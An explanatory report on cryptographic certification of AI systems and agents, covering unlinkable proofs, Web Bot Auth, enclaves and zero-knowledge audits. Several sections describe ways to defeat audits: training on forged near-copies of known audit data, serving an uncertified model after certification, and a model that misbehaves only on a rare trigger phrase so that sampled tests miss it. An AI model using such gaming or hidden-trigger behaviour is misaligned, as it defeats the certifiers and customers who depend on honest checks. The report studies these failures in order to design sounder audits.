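# Proving that an AI system meets a standard to many verifiers without linking the proofs

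## Who proves what to whom, and why linked sessions matter

Companies that build or run AI systems often have to show outsiders that a system meets some standard. A customer may ask for evidence of a security test, a regulator for evidence of an evaluation, and a website for some assurance about the program filling in its forms. Companies usually provide this with a certificate. A body that the outsiders trust examines the system and signs a record of the result, which the owner shows to whoever asks. Each recipient can keep a copy, and because the copies match, recipients can compare them and link the owner's separate uses of the certificate. Since the 1980s cryptographers have worked on certificates that owners can reuse without making those uses linkable. Engineers are now trying to adapt these methods for AI agents, which are programs that browse, book and buy on a person's behalf.

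The *certifier* checks an AI system against a standard and signs the result. The *holder* has the certificate and uses it to prove things. A *verifier*, such as a website, a customer, a regulator or another agent, checks the holder's proof. Cryptographers call the certifier an issuer, and some drafts for web standards call it an anchor. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, splits the job between an attester, who evaluates the agent, and an issuer, who hands out the credential. In this report, the certifier does both.

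### One agent, three sites

Suppose a certifier tests a personal assistant agent against a safety standard, which might require the agent to resist instructions hidden in web pages and ask its user before spending money. The agent passes, and the certifier issues a certificate to this one copy of it, which works for one user. The next day the user has it buy a blood-glucose meter from a shop, book an appointment at a diabetes clinic, and fill in an application for a disability benefit on a government site. All three sites admit only certified agents, so the agent shows its certificate to each.

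What the sites can do with those three showings depends on how digital signatures work. The signer generates two related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer then uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string, from a document. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can check that someone with the private key signed exactly that document. Changing a single letter makes the check fail, and nobody has a practical way to make a valid signature without the private key.

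Signatures usually work on a hash of the document, because documents can be long. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. A certifier can tie a certificate to a model without including the model by writing in the hash of its weights (the numbers that the model learned in training). But a hash does not fully hide the file. Anyone who can guess the file can check the guess by hashing it, and two parties who see the same hash know that it came from the same file.

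The agent's certificate contains the name of the standard, an expiry date, the agent's public key, and the certifier's signature over all of these. To show that it did not copy the certificate from another agent, the agent signs a random number that the site has just sent. Neither the certificate nor the signed number includes the user's name, but the shop, the clinic and the government office all receive the same public key and certifier's signature, which the agent cannot change without invalidating the certificate. If the sites pool their logs, or a data broker buys them, a search for the key or signature links the three visits. The shop's delivery address can then be added to the clinic's record. With the same logs, the certifier could also link the visits to the party it issued the certificate to.

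Websites can already track visitors to some extent. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes how the details that sites collect to block bots, such as IP addresses, also serve to track people for advertising. Those details are imprecise, because addresses change and several people may share one. A signature, by contrast, identifies the certificate exactly every time. The agent lacks unlinkability, the property that nobody can tell whether two presentations (acts of proving something to a verifier) came from the same holder.

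### Two kinds of holder

When the AI system is an agent, the person at risk is its user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, lists everyday tasks a person might hand to an agent: getting around websites with a disability, looking for a new contract without alerting current clients, finding affordable housing, managing a medical condition. She worries that using an agent discloses more than browsing does. An airline's log shows that someone looked at flights, while an agent's instructions may show that the person needs a flight suited to a particular illness, below a certain price, in time for a job interview that their employer must not hear about. No single party to the booking needs all of that, but she fears that separate services could piece it together.

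A developer differs from other holders because it usually deals with customers and regulators under its own name and has no reason to hide from them, but it has to protect information about how they are connected. For example, a developer might supply the same certified model to an insurer, a bank and the bank's chief competitor, each of which sells the result under its own brand. If every deployment displays the same certificate, or the same hash of the weights, an outsider who collects certificates can work out who buys from whom, how many clients the developer has in each market, and which supposedly independent products would fail together if the model had a flaw. Regulators may have a good claim to know which products would fail together, and competitors have a weaker one, but an ordinary certificate gives both the same information.

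The two cases therefore need somewhat different protection. The agent's user needs to keep verifiers from recognising a returning visitor. The developer can often accept being recognised by each customer, as long as customers cannot compare what they hold and outsiders cannot collect it.

### Proving without showing

Two further tools make it possible to prove something about a certificate while keeping the certificate back.

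A commitment fixes a secret value without revealing it. In the simplest kind, the holder of a message *m* picks a long random number *r* and publishes *C* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is a hash function. An outsider cannot check a guess at *m* without also guessing *r*. This property is called hiding. The holder cannot later claim to have committed to something else, since that would take two inputs with the same hash. This property is called binding. To open the commitment, the holder publishes *r* and *m* so that anyone can recompute *C*. If a developer commits to the same weights twice with different random numbers, the two commitments look unrelated, whereas plain hashes of the weights would be identical.

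A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend always answers correctly. This property is called *completeness*, and it means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. If the colours were the same, the friend could only guess, and would get through twenty rounds about once in a million attempts. This property is called *soundness*, and it means that a false statement almost never passes. The man learns from the answers only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew, so he could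 have written a convincing record of the whole game without the friend. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier could have produced everything he sees without the prover.

A website cannot run twenty rounds with every visitor, so practical systems commonly derive the challenges from a hash and send the proof as one message. In the example, the agent would keep its certificate to itself and prove to the shop that it has *some* unexpired certificate for this standard, signed by this certifier. It would make new proofs for the clinic and the government site, each with fresh random numbers. Each site would get a valid proof, and no two proofs would share a string that could be used to match them.

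### The case for agents with names

Many website operators would rather have an agent that always arrives under the same name, but the web's existing ways of identifying a program are poor. A program describes itself in a line of free text, the user-agent string, which any program can copy. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, reports that Amazon's core complaint in its suit against the AI company Perplexity is that Perplexity's Comet presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. IP addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them to one customer after another.

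Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 and an IETF working group adopted on 1 September 2026, replaces both with a signature. In the current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the agent's operator generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address that it controls. The agent signs each request, covering at least the name of the site it is visiting. It attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers, the times the signature was created and expires, and the key's address. The site fetches the key, checks the signature and from then on identifies the agent by that address. Operators can replace their keys as often as they like without losing their standing, because the address stays the same.

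Identifying bots has real benefits, which Nottingham (2026) sets out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*. A site under heavy load today usually blocks an IP address, and with it everyone else who uses the address, perhaps indefinitely. If the site knows the bot's name, it can block the bot alone. A name also lets a bot keep its reputation. Without one, a well-behaved bot that moves to another hosting company loses the trust its old addresses had earned, which puts small operators at a disadvantage against those who own their addresses. A site can also audit a named bot, for instance by checking whether it respects robots.txt, the file in which sites state what bots may fetch. Nottingham finds little dispute about this last use. Flanagan adds that identification helps to settle liability, because when an agent overspends or leaks a confidential document, someone has to establish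 which parties were involved and what authority each had. Identification may also help agents that want to be let in. According to a presentation on Google's reCAPTCHA at a 2025 IETF meeting, anti-abuse systems treat automation as suspect, so honest agents are "guilty by association" until they can set themselves apart.

Use of the protocol is still patchy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only a subset and advises sites to keep their older checks as the default. Rijo (2026) also reports, in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, that Meta began signing some requests from its consumer agent Muse around 12 October 2026, but few of Muse's requests carry a signature so far.

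Meunier and Major state that a valid signature establishes only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. It is not evidence that the operator is honest or that the site should grant the request. A blocked operator can also abandon one address and set up another; the protocol is meant for honest clients who want to be recognised. Blocking by name therefore works best against operators with a reputation to lose, and a site worried about the rest has to admit only names it already trusts.

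The name also usually identifies the service and not the user, which matters for the shop and the clinic. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's illustration of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. A bank notices that one of the four is guessing passwords, but it has only dealt with Ezra, so it can either ban her, which shuts out the other three, or do nothing. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Cloudflare offered its customers a partial remedy, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

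This gap provides much of the user's protection. If a million people use one service, the three sites in the example see the same name and learn only that each had a visit from one of a million people. If the user runs a private agent under a private address, the name is as revealing as the certificate was. Meunier and Major therefore warn against tying a key to a particular person, and they tell agents that do not wish to identify themselves to use another protocol. Any identifier that lets a site single out one user has to be different at every site, or the sites can use it to match that user's visits.

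### The case against

The main objection to named agents concerns power more than privacy. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, point out that a site able to recognise each bot can discriminate against bots that act in the public interest. Their examples are government sites that block bots tracking police activity, employment or housing sites that block bots looking for discrimination, and shops that block price comparison. The housing case is the most troubling because the site could do worse than block the bot. Nottingham notes that some sites want to serve different content to different bots. A landlord's site that recognises an investigator's bot could show it listings with no sign of discrimination, and the investigator would report finding none.

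Nottingham also records the fear that, if signing becomes the norm, every new bot may need an accepted name before it can do anything, which would favour companies that already have one. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes a related complaint about Cloudflare, whose programme for approved bots requires operators to apply, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. These requirements are sensible quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but they also restrict who can run bots on the wider web. But some bots belong to companies far more powerful than the sites they visit, and Nottingham is right that weakening the sites' position does not always help the weaker party.

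Rescorla and Barnes propose a compromise similar to the zero-knowledge proof above. The bot registers with a certifier, and the site learns only that its visitor is one of that certifier's approved bots. How much a site loses depends on why it wanted the bot's name. According to Nottingham, a site does not need to know who a bot is to deal with excessive traffic or to admit only bots that a third party has certified. The three sites in the example asked only for such certification. Lists of particular bots to admit or refuse do imply a real-world identity. Rescorla and Barnes concede that their scheme does not support such lists or the auditing of a bot's behaviour, and that it makes some patterns of misuse harder to detect. If the clinic caught the agent trying to open other patients' records, it could not use the proof it had accepted that morning to tell the certifier which agent was responsible,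 or to recognise that agent the next day.

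## What a certificate about an AI system can establish

The assistant in the example had a certificate for resisting instructions hidden in web pages. A computer can't check that standard until someone decides which pages to use, what counts as resisting, and how many failures to allow. Those decisions turn the standard into a *predicate*, a function that takes some data and returns yes or no. Signatures, hardware reports and zero-knowledge proofs all work on predicates. If the certifier chooses a predicate that tests the standard poorly, even perfect cryptography can establish only that the system passed that test.

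### From a standard to a predicate

Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of an office that grants a benefit to anyone who earns less than $30,000. The threshold is public, and an applicant can prove that their income is below it without revealing the income.

Predicates about AI systems have the same shape, but the private input may be a model with billions of weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) collects several from earlier research. For accuracy, the certifier takes a set *S* of test examples with known answers, and the predicate returns yes if the model gets at most a fraction *t* of them wrong. For demographic parity, a common notion of fairness, it returns yes if the model's approval rates for two groups of people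 differ by at most *t*. A predicate can also cover the data and training, returning yes if a declared training procedure, run on a declared dataset, produces exactly these weights. A certifier can join such conditions with "and".

A predicate about running software is often easier to write, and it can be narrow. For example, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent's developer prove that a particular open-source guardrail, a program that screens what an agent takes in or does, ran when the agent produced a response. The paper warns developers not to advertise this as a proof of safety, since a guardrail can run correctly and still miss an attack.

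### Signatures and enclaves

Most certifiers run the test themselves and sign the result. A verifier who accepts the signature trusts that the certifier tested the right system, tested it competently, and reported the result honestly. The developer and the certifier also have to trust each other, because a thorough test may require the weights, which the developer wants to keep secret, and the test loses its value if the developer trains on the questions. Contracts and manual procedures currently handle most of these problems.

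A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can replace much of that mutual trust. It is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can produce a report, signed with a hardware key, of which software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to run an audit in which neither side sees the other's secrets. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates an encryption key, and the hardware's report ties the key to the image. The developer checks the report and sends the model's weights encrypted under that key. The certifier does the same with the test code and questions. The test code then runs against the model in a sandbox, so that neither can interfere with the rest of the enclave, and outputs one overall result. The hardware signs a record containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result,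 and the enclave adds the record to a public log.

The design also allows for enclaves that are too small for the full model. Before the test, the developer can have an enclave *quantise* the model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits, and publish a signed record that the small model came from the large one. After the audit, users talk to the model inside another enclave, which shuts down if the hash of its weights does not match the hash of the audited weights. Each reply comes with a signed record that links it to the model, the model's test result and the user's prompt.

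Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion weights, quantised to 4 bits each. The enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), and the model produced 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU. Running without a GPU therefore multiplied the price by almost 22, and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

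The small, quantised model was also less accurate. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the unquantised model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a shorter context, and they treat an audit of the small model as a valid approximation for the large one. A verifier may reasonably want more than this approximation, because a 7.5-point gap on one benchmark is a reason to expect gaps on others.

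A verifier who relies on such an audit no longer needs to trust the developer's or the certifier's account of the test, but must trust the company that made the hardware, which for the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each verifier can rely on whichever maker it trusts. This protects the result but puts the secrets at greater risk, since a single broken enclave would leak the weights and the questions.

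The verifier also depends on the certifier's choice of test. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes enclaves for agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Bicakci notes that applicants would get evidence that the declared model applied the declared scoring rules to their application, but no evidence that the score was fair.

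### Certification by zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can do the same job without special hardware. The developer rewrites the model's computation as a very long series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, with lookup tables for the operations that do not fit this form, and proves that every step is correct. Luck and colleagues explain the procedure with an insurance company that uses a private model to approve or deny claims:

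1. The insurer commits to the model's weights and sends the commitment to the certifier.
2. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the model inside the commitment satisfies the predicate on a set of audit data.
3. The certifier signs the commitment.
4. When a customer submits a claim, the insurer returns a decision and a proof that the committed model produced it from that customer's claim. The customer checks the proof and the certifier's signature.

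The signed commitment is a fixed string, so customers could compare the strings they were shown and tell that they are dealing with the same model, unless the insurer proves that it has a signed commitment without showing it.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure changes what a customer has to trust but does not remove the need for trust. A customer no longer has to trust a hardware maker or the insurer's honesty about the computation, but does have to trust the proof system and the mechanism that ties each proof to the right files. Some proof systems also need a one-off setup that involves secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the participants have to run the setup where others can watch. The certifier also has to have chosen a sensible predicate and suitable audit data.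 Because the proof covers a rounded version of the model, with relative errors of up to one part in a thousand in current tools, someone has to check that the rounding cannot turn a fail into a pass.

### What the proofs cost

For years, proofs about large models took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) gives 2,646 seconds per token for a general-purpose system on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. It also reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system built for language models, took 986 seconds to commit to the 13-billion-weight version and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A pass can cover a whole text at once, so the proof for a 2,048-token text took about 0.4 seconds per token. Later figures for zkLLM vary. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*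 (2026) estimates 25.5 minutes for 32 layers of a model on a somewhat slower setup.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight and per token, which is 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM and 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. That model has 32 billion weights, so Sable takes 15 to 24 thousandths of a second per token. Some of the improvement comes from a faster GPU, and Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they could leak something about the weights. But FlashProve, another 2026 system in the comparison, has zero-knowledge proofs and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second. It handles a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and the figure counts only those weights.

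Other researchers save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of its layers, though the result for that size comes from a single run. A developer who altered one layer would go undetected whenever the sample missed that layer. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to every intermediate value in the computation. The developer then opens only the values along a path through the network, which the verifier checks in about 12 milliseconds. But the developer has to reveal the weights along that path, and the assurance is weaker than that of a full proof.

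*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* finds that the published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token, and are ten to a thousand times slower than running the model alone. A 500-token answer would therefore take between ten seconds and seven and a half minutes to prove. An insurer that takes days over a claim can wait that long, but a shop waiting for an agent to load a page probably can't.

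Proofs about small values take far less computation than proofs about a model. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, measured 6.2 milliseconds to prove that a private 32-bit number is under a limit and 1 millisecond to check the proof, on one processor core. It is therefore sensible for an agent to prove properties of the model once, at the audit, and afterwards to prove only that a certifier signed the result.

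Proving that a developer trained a model in a particular way is still impractical for large models, because the proof has to cover every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports proving times for earlier systems. One needs 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10 million weights, and another takes 100 hours to prove that a model with 41,000 weights was trained with a privacy-protecting method. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves that the finished model reaches a given score on text that the certifier chooses. For texts of 512 tokens, it estimates that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, and that checking takes under half a second. Committing to the 13-billion-weight model would take about another half hour, but only once. These estimates are sums of separate measurements for each type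 of operation on made-up inputs, not timings of a complete proof.

### Passing the audit with a bad model

The four steps above do not specify when the insurer first sees the audit data. Luck and colleagues show that the certificate's whole value can depend on this timing.

Suppose the insurer wants to deny nearly every claim, and the certifier requires 95% accuracy. If the insurer knows the audit examples in advance, it can forge a training set that contains each audit example with its correct answer, surrounded by near-copies labeled "deny". Each near-copy has one feature changed by a small amount ε. The insurer then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions about their features, until it fits every training example. Luck and colleagues prove that such a tree approves a claim only if every feature of the claim is within ε of a single audit example. The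 tree therefore gets every audit example right and denies almost all other claims.

A proof of correct training does not help, because the insurer cheated when it made the data, then correctly trained the model on the data it committed to.

In experiments on six public datasets, including census, credit and crime data, a version of this attack produced models with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack on fairness produced models with almost no gap between men and women on the audit data and nearly the largest possible gap elsewhere. The statistical tests that Luck and colleagues used to compare the training data with the audit data caught none of the forged sets, because the attacker can add more copies of the audit examples until the two sets look alike.

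A developer can also attack certificates of differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The amount of noise depends on how much a single record can affect the model. If the developer puts many copies of one person's record into the training data, that person's effect increases and the standard amount of noise no longer hides it. The developer does not need to know the audit data for this attack to work.

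The evidence is weaker for neural networks, the kind of model behind AI agents. On census employment data, Luck and colleagues trained networks that averaged 88.82% accuracy on the audit data and 69.83% on fresh data. That gap is serious but much smaller than the one for decision trees, and the mathematical guarantee does not apply to neural networks. None of the experiments used a language model. Still, a developer could inflate a language model's score more simply, by training it on the answers to a known test.

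Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable outright, and the other three are vulnerable if the certifier uses a public dataset, which their designers suggest as an option. Of the three that resist the attacks, one makes the developer commit to the model before the client reveals the test data, and two keep checking the model while it is in use. Luck and colleagues do not claim to have broken the cryptography. The proofs correctly establish that a model did well on a particular dataset, but they are not evidence of how well it does on other data.

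### Choosing the audit data after the commitment

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the certifier draws a fresh random sample of *n* examples. The developer then proves the predicate on that sample. Luck and colleagues call this *commit-sample-prove*.

To see what it guarantees, let ℓ be the model's true error rate over all the cases it might meet, and ℓ_S its error rate on the sample. The certifier wants ℓ to be at most *t*, and passes the model if ℓ_S is at most *t* + δ, where δ is a small margin for bad luck. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far an average over independent samples can stray from the true value:

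Pr[ |ℓ_S − ℓ| ≥ δ ] ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. If the limit *t* is 5%, a model with a true error rate of 5% or less fails the audit less than one time in a thousand, and a model with a true error rate above 9% passes less than one time in a thousand. A model with a true error rate between 5% and 9% may pass or fail. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The same reasoning works for demographic parity, but the size of the smaller group determines the strength of the guarantee, so a certifier who cares about a rare group needs a lot of data about it.

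Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the model does not depend on the sample, and the commitment ensures this by fixing the model first. But a commitment is binding only because nobody has a practical way to open it to two different values. In principle, one commitment could stand for several models, and a cheating developer could use whichever one passes. Luck and colleagues handle this by supposing that someone runs a successful cheat twice, with a fresh sample the second time, and recovers the model behind each proof. If the two models differ, the cheat has opened one commitment in two ways, which is supposed to be infeasible. If they are the same, a bad model has passed on a sample it does not depend on, which rarely happens.

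Liang and colleagues use the same order in their system for language models. They estimate 131 seconds for a 512-token pass through a 13-billion-weight model. If each of 10,000 examples needed its own pass, one GPU would need about 15 days. A developer could split the work across many GPUs, and shorter examples could share a pass, so this is practical for an audit done once per model.

The developer sees the sample during the proof, so the certifier needs new data for each audit. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting fresh data regularly, auditing continuously on real users' queries, or using further cryptography to hide the data during the audit. Another option is an enclave, as in the design of Schnabl and colleagues, which keeps the questions encrypted. The certifier also has to limit the number of attempts, because a developer who could submit a thousand bad models would have up to a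 50% chance of getting one through. The remedy does not fix certificates of differential privacy, because the developer must supply the training data for those. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the developer could prove that no one appears twice, but they leave the design to future work.

### Running a different model after the audit

A developer with a genuine certificate can still serve customers a model other than the certified one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the *deployment integrity gap* and compare it to the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen cars whose software behaved differently during emissions tests.

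The insurer closes the gap by proving that each decision came from the committed model. Where this takes too much computation, a developer can instead run the service in an enclave that reports the hash of the model it has loaded, or prove only a random sample of its answers. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system called IMMACULATE that proves a random sample and adds every answer to a chain of hashes, so that the developer cannot rewrite the unproved ones afterwards. If a developer had to prove a random 1% of answers, chosen after it had given them, and used a cheaper model for a thousand answers, it would avoid detection less than once in 20,000 times. For a single answer, it would avoid detection 99 times out of 100, so sampling suits a customer worried about routine cost-cutting better than one worried about a particular medical or financial decision.

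An agent is harder to certify because its behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software as well as its weights. A proof about the weights doesn't cover the rest. An enclave's report can cover all the software it loads, which is a good reason to prefer enclaves for agents even if proofs come to need little compute.

### Properties that resist a predicate

Many standards people care about have no obvious predicate. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. A language model could judge this, and the developer could then prove which model judged which message and what the verdict was, but not that the verdict was right.

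Words like "safe" also face mathematical obstacles. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether to let a computer run a given program on a given input. The guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. If a program's behaviour determines whether it is dangerous, and some programs are dangerous and others are not, then no algorithm can be both sound and complete. Such an algorithm would solve an undecidable problem, which is one that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

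The paper's title overstates what follows from its theorem, which rules out only a perfect check over all possible programs. A certifier can use an imperfect check that blocks some harmless actions to be sure of blocking the dangerous ones, or one with a small, measured error rate. It can certify that a model refused at least 98% of 10,000 harmful requests drawn from a stated collection, and leave the verifier to judge how much that matters, but it cannot certify that the model is "safe" without qualification.

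"Not deceptive" is even harder to certify, because deception may be rare and deliberate. Suppose a model behaves well except when a request contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one request out of a million. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing no such request, in which case the model passes with a perfect score. The guarantee from commit-sample-prove still holds, since the model's overall error rate is tiny. But it covers only the average error rate, so a verifier can't use it to rule out a hidden instruction.

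### True proofs of false inputs

Even a well-chosen predicate depends on its input data. In Gopalakrishna's main example, a trading agent has to show that a client's order is within a $10 million limit. The agent commits to the amount, $7.35 million, and proves that the committed number is below the limit. If the client had ordered $12.5 million and the agent had still committed to $7.35 million, the proof would be just as valid, because nothing ties the committed number to the company's records. In the privacy attack of Luck and colleagues, the developer similarly proves correct training on data that break the assumptions behind the certificate.

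Gopalakrishna's partial solution is to have an enclave read the amount and make the proof. The enclave's hardware report contains a hash of the commitment, and the proof depends on a hash of the report, so a cheat cannot combine a genuine report with someone else's proof. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a simulated enclave. The method also shows which program read the amount but not that the amount was genuine, because the computer hosting the enclave could give it false data. To prevent that, the enclave needs an encrypted connection to the company's records that the host cannot read or alter.

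A certificate may rest on records that are wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a program ran correctly from evidence that its data came from a particular source. A program can prove that it took New York's weather from a certain website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, a developer could prove that it trained a model only on files that a supplier had signed as licensed, even if the supplier had no right to license them.

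## What unlinkability means and when it fails

Even if the certifier chose a sensible test and the assistant passed it, the user still wants the shop, the clinic and the benefit office to be unable to match the three visits. Checking whether a design achieves this requires defining "unable" precisely.

### The linking game

Cryptographers define unlinkability through a game between an adversary, who wants to link visits, and an honest referee:

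1. The adversary picks two certified holders, A and B, and a statement that is true of both, such as "this agent has an unexpired certificate for the standard".
2. The adversary asks A and B for as many presentations of that statement as it likes.
3. The referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether A or B makes one more presentation, and hands the result to the adversary.
4. The adversary asks for further presentations if it wants them, then guesses which of the two holders the coin selected.

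Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure the adversary's *advantage*, |Pr[correct guess] − ½|. A scheme is unlinkable if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a tiny advantage, such as 2^(−100).

The assistant's ordinary certificate fails because the adversary can ask A for a presentation in step 2, note the public key, and win every time by checking whether the referee's presentation has the same key. Anyone who could tell whether two presentations came from one holder could win the same way, so a scheme that is secure in the game is also unlinkable in the everyday sense. If the advantage from one presentation is at most ε, the advantage from *n* presentations by the same holder is at most *n*ε, so a billion presentations would raise a bound of 2^(−100) to only about 2^(−70).

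Unlinkability requires the proven statement to be true of both holders. If only A had passed a test for giving medical advice, a proof that it passed would identify A, however good the cryptography was. In *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, Slamanig (2025) notes that unlinkability can hold only among holders who could reveal the same facts.

### Who cooperates with whom

Slamanig sorts the versions of unlinkability by who is trying to break it. A single verifier may try to recognise a returning visitor, or verifiers may cooperate, as when the shop and the clinic sell their logs to the same broker. The certifier may also try to learn where holders use their certificates. Single sign-on, the "log in with" button on many websites, does not prevent this, since the company behind the button handles every login. In the strongest version, the certifier and the verifiers pool everything, so the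 adversary in the game also has the certifier's records and signing key.

Slamanig considers the pooled version more realistic than the others. Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025) also assume it in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*, which describes their system for letting people unlock doors or cross borders without carrying documents.

The user of an agent needs this strongest version. The certifier may know the user's name and payment details, so matching one log entry to its records would identify the person behind an anonymous visit. A company that both approves bots and screens traffic for many sites, as Cloudflare does, could make that match without colluding with anyone. The developer who supplies an insurer and two rival banks can often accept a weaker version, because a contract may be enough to stop its certifier from sharing what it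 knows.

The adversary can also record presentations now and try to link them later, for example with a large quantum computer, which could break much of today's public-key cryptography. In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a draft for the IETF, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) therefore want unlinkability to hold even against such a computer. They don't ask for the same protection against forgery, because a forger who gets a quantum computer later cannot use it to enter a site today.

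### Other properties that resemble unlinkability

Keeping a model confidential does not make its certificates unlinkable. In the previous section's insurance company example, the weights stayed secret, but customers could still compare the signed commitment. Conversely, if thousands of operators ran a model with public weights, each could make unlinkable presentations about it.

Pseudonymity means using a stable name other than one's real name. The assistant's public key is a pseudonym, but it doesn't prevent linking because the assistant uses it everywhere. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) calls numbers such as the US Social Security number "universal join keys" because anyone with two databases that contain them can merge the records.

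A proof is *non-transferable* if it convinces only the verifier it was made for. For example, the colour-blind man's record of the game with the balls wouldn't convince anyone else, since he could have made it up. One-message proofs usually lack this property. The clinic could forward the assistant's proof to a data broker, who could check it and learn that some certified agent had visited, though not which one, so the proof is unlinkable but transferable. A proof can also be linkable but non-transferable, because two sites that trust each other's logs can match a repeated key even if the logs would convince nobody else. Slamanig uses "non-transferability" to mean something different, that a holder can't lend or copy its credential.

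### Certificates with hidden fields

Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal some fields of a certificate and hide the rest. In the usual method, the certifier signs a list of hash commitments, one for each field. The holder shows the whole signed list and opens only the commitments for the fields it wants to reveal.

This protects the hidden fields but doesn't prevent linking. The IETF standard for such certificates, from November 2025, gives the example of a user in Tokyo whose certificate has ten fields, including name, phone number and date of birth, and who reveals only the country and region. The verifier also receives sixteen hashes, the certifier's signature, and the certificate's exact issue and expiry times. These are the same for every verifier, so two verifiers can match the user as reliably as if they both had the name. Six of the hashes are decoys that hide how many fields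 there are, but they don't change between verifiers either.

An AI certificate in this format could hide the model's name, test scores and owner, but the shop and the clinic could still match it. The European Union's planned digital identity wallet used the same approach. Slamanig reports that cryptographers invited to comment on the wallet recommended anonymous credentials instead.

### Batches of one-use certificates

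The simplest fix is for the agent to use each certificate only once. The certifier issues a batch of certificates, each with its own random numbers, signature and public key for the holder, so the shop and the clinic receive unrelated strings. A draft on proof formats from the IETF (2025) describes a method of this kind and notes that it stops being unlinkable if the holder shows the same certificate again, so the holder has to keep fetching new ones.

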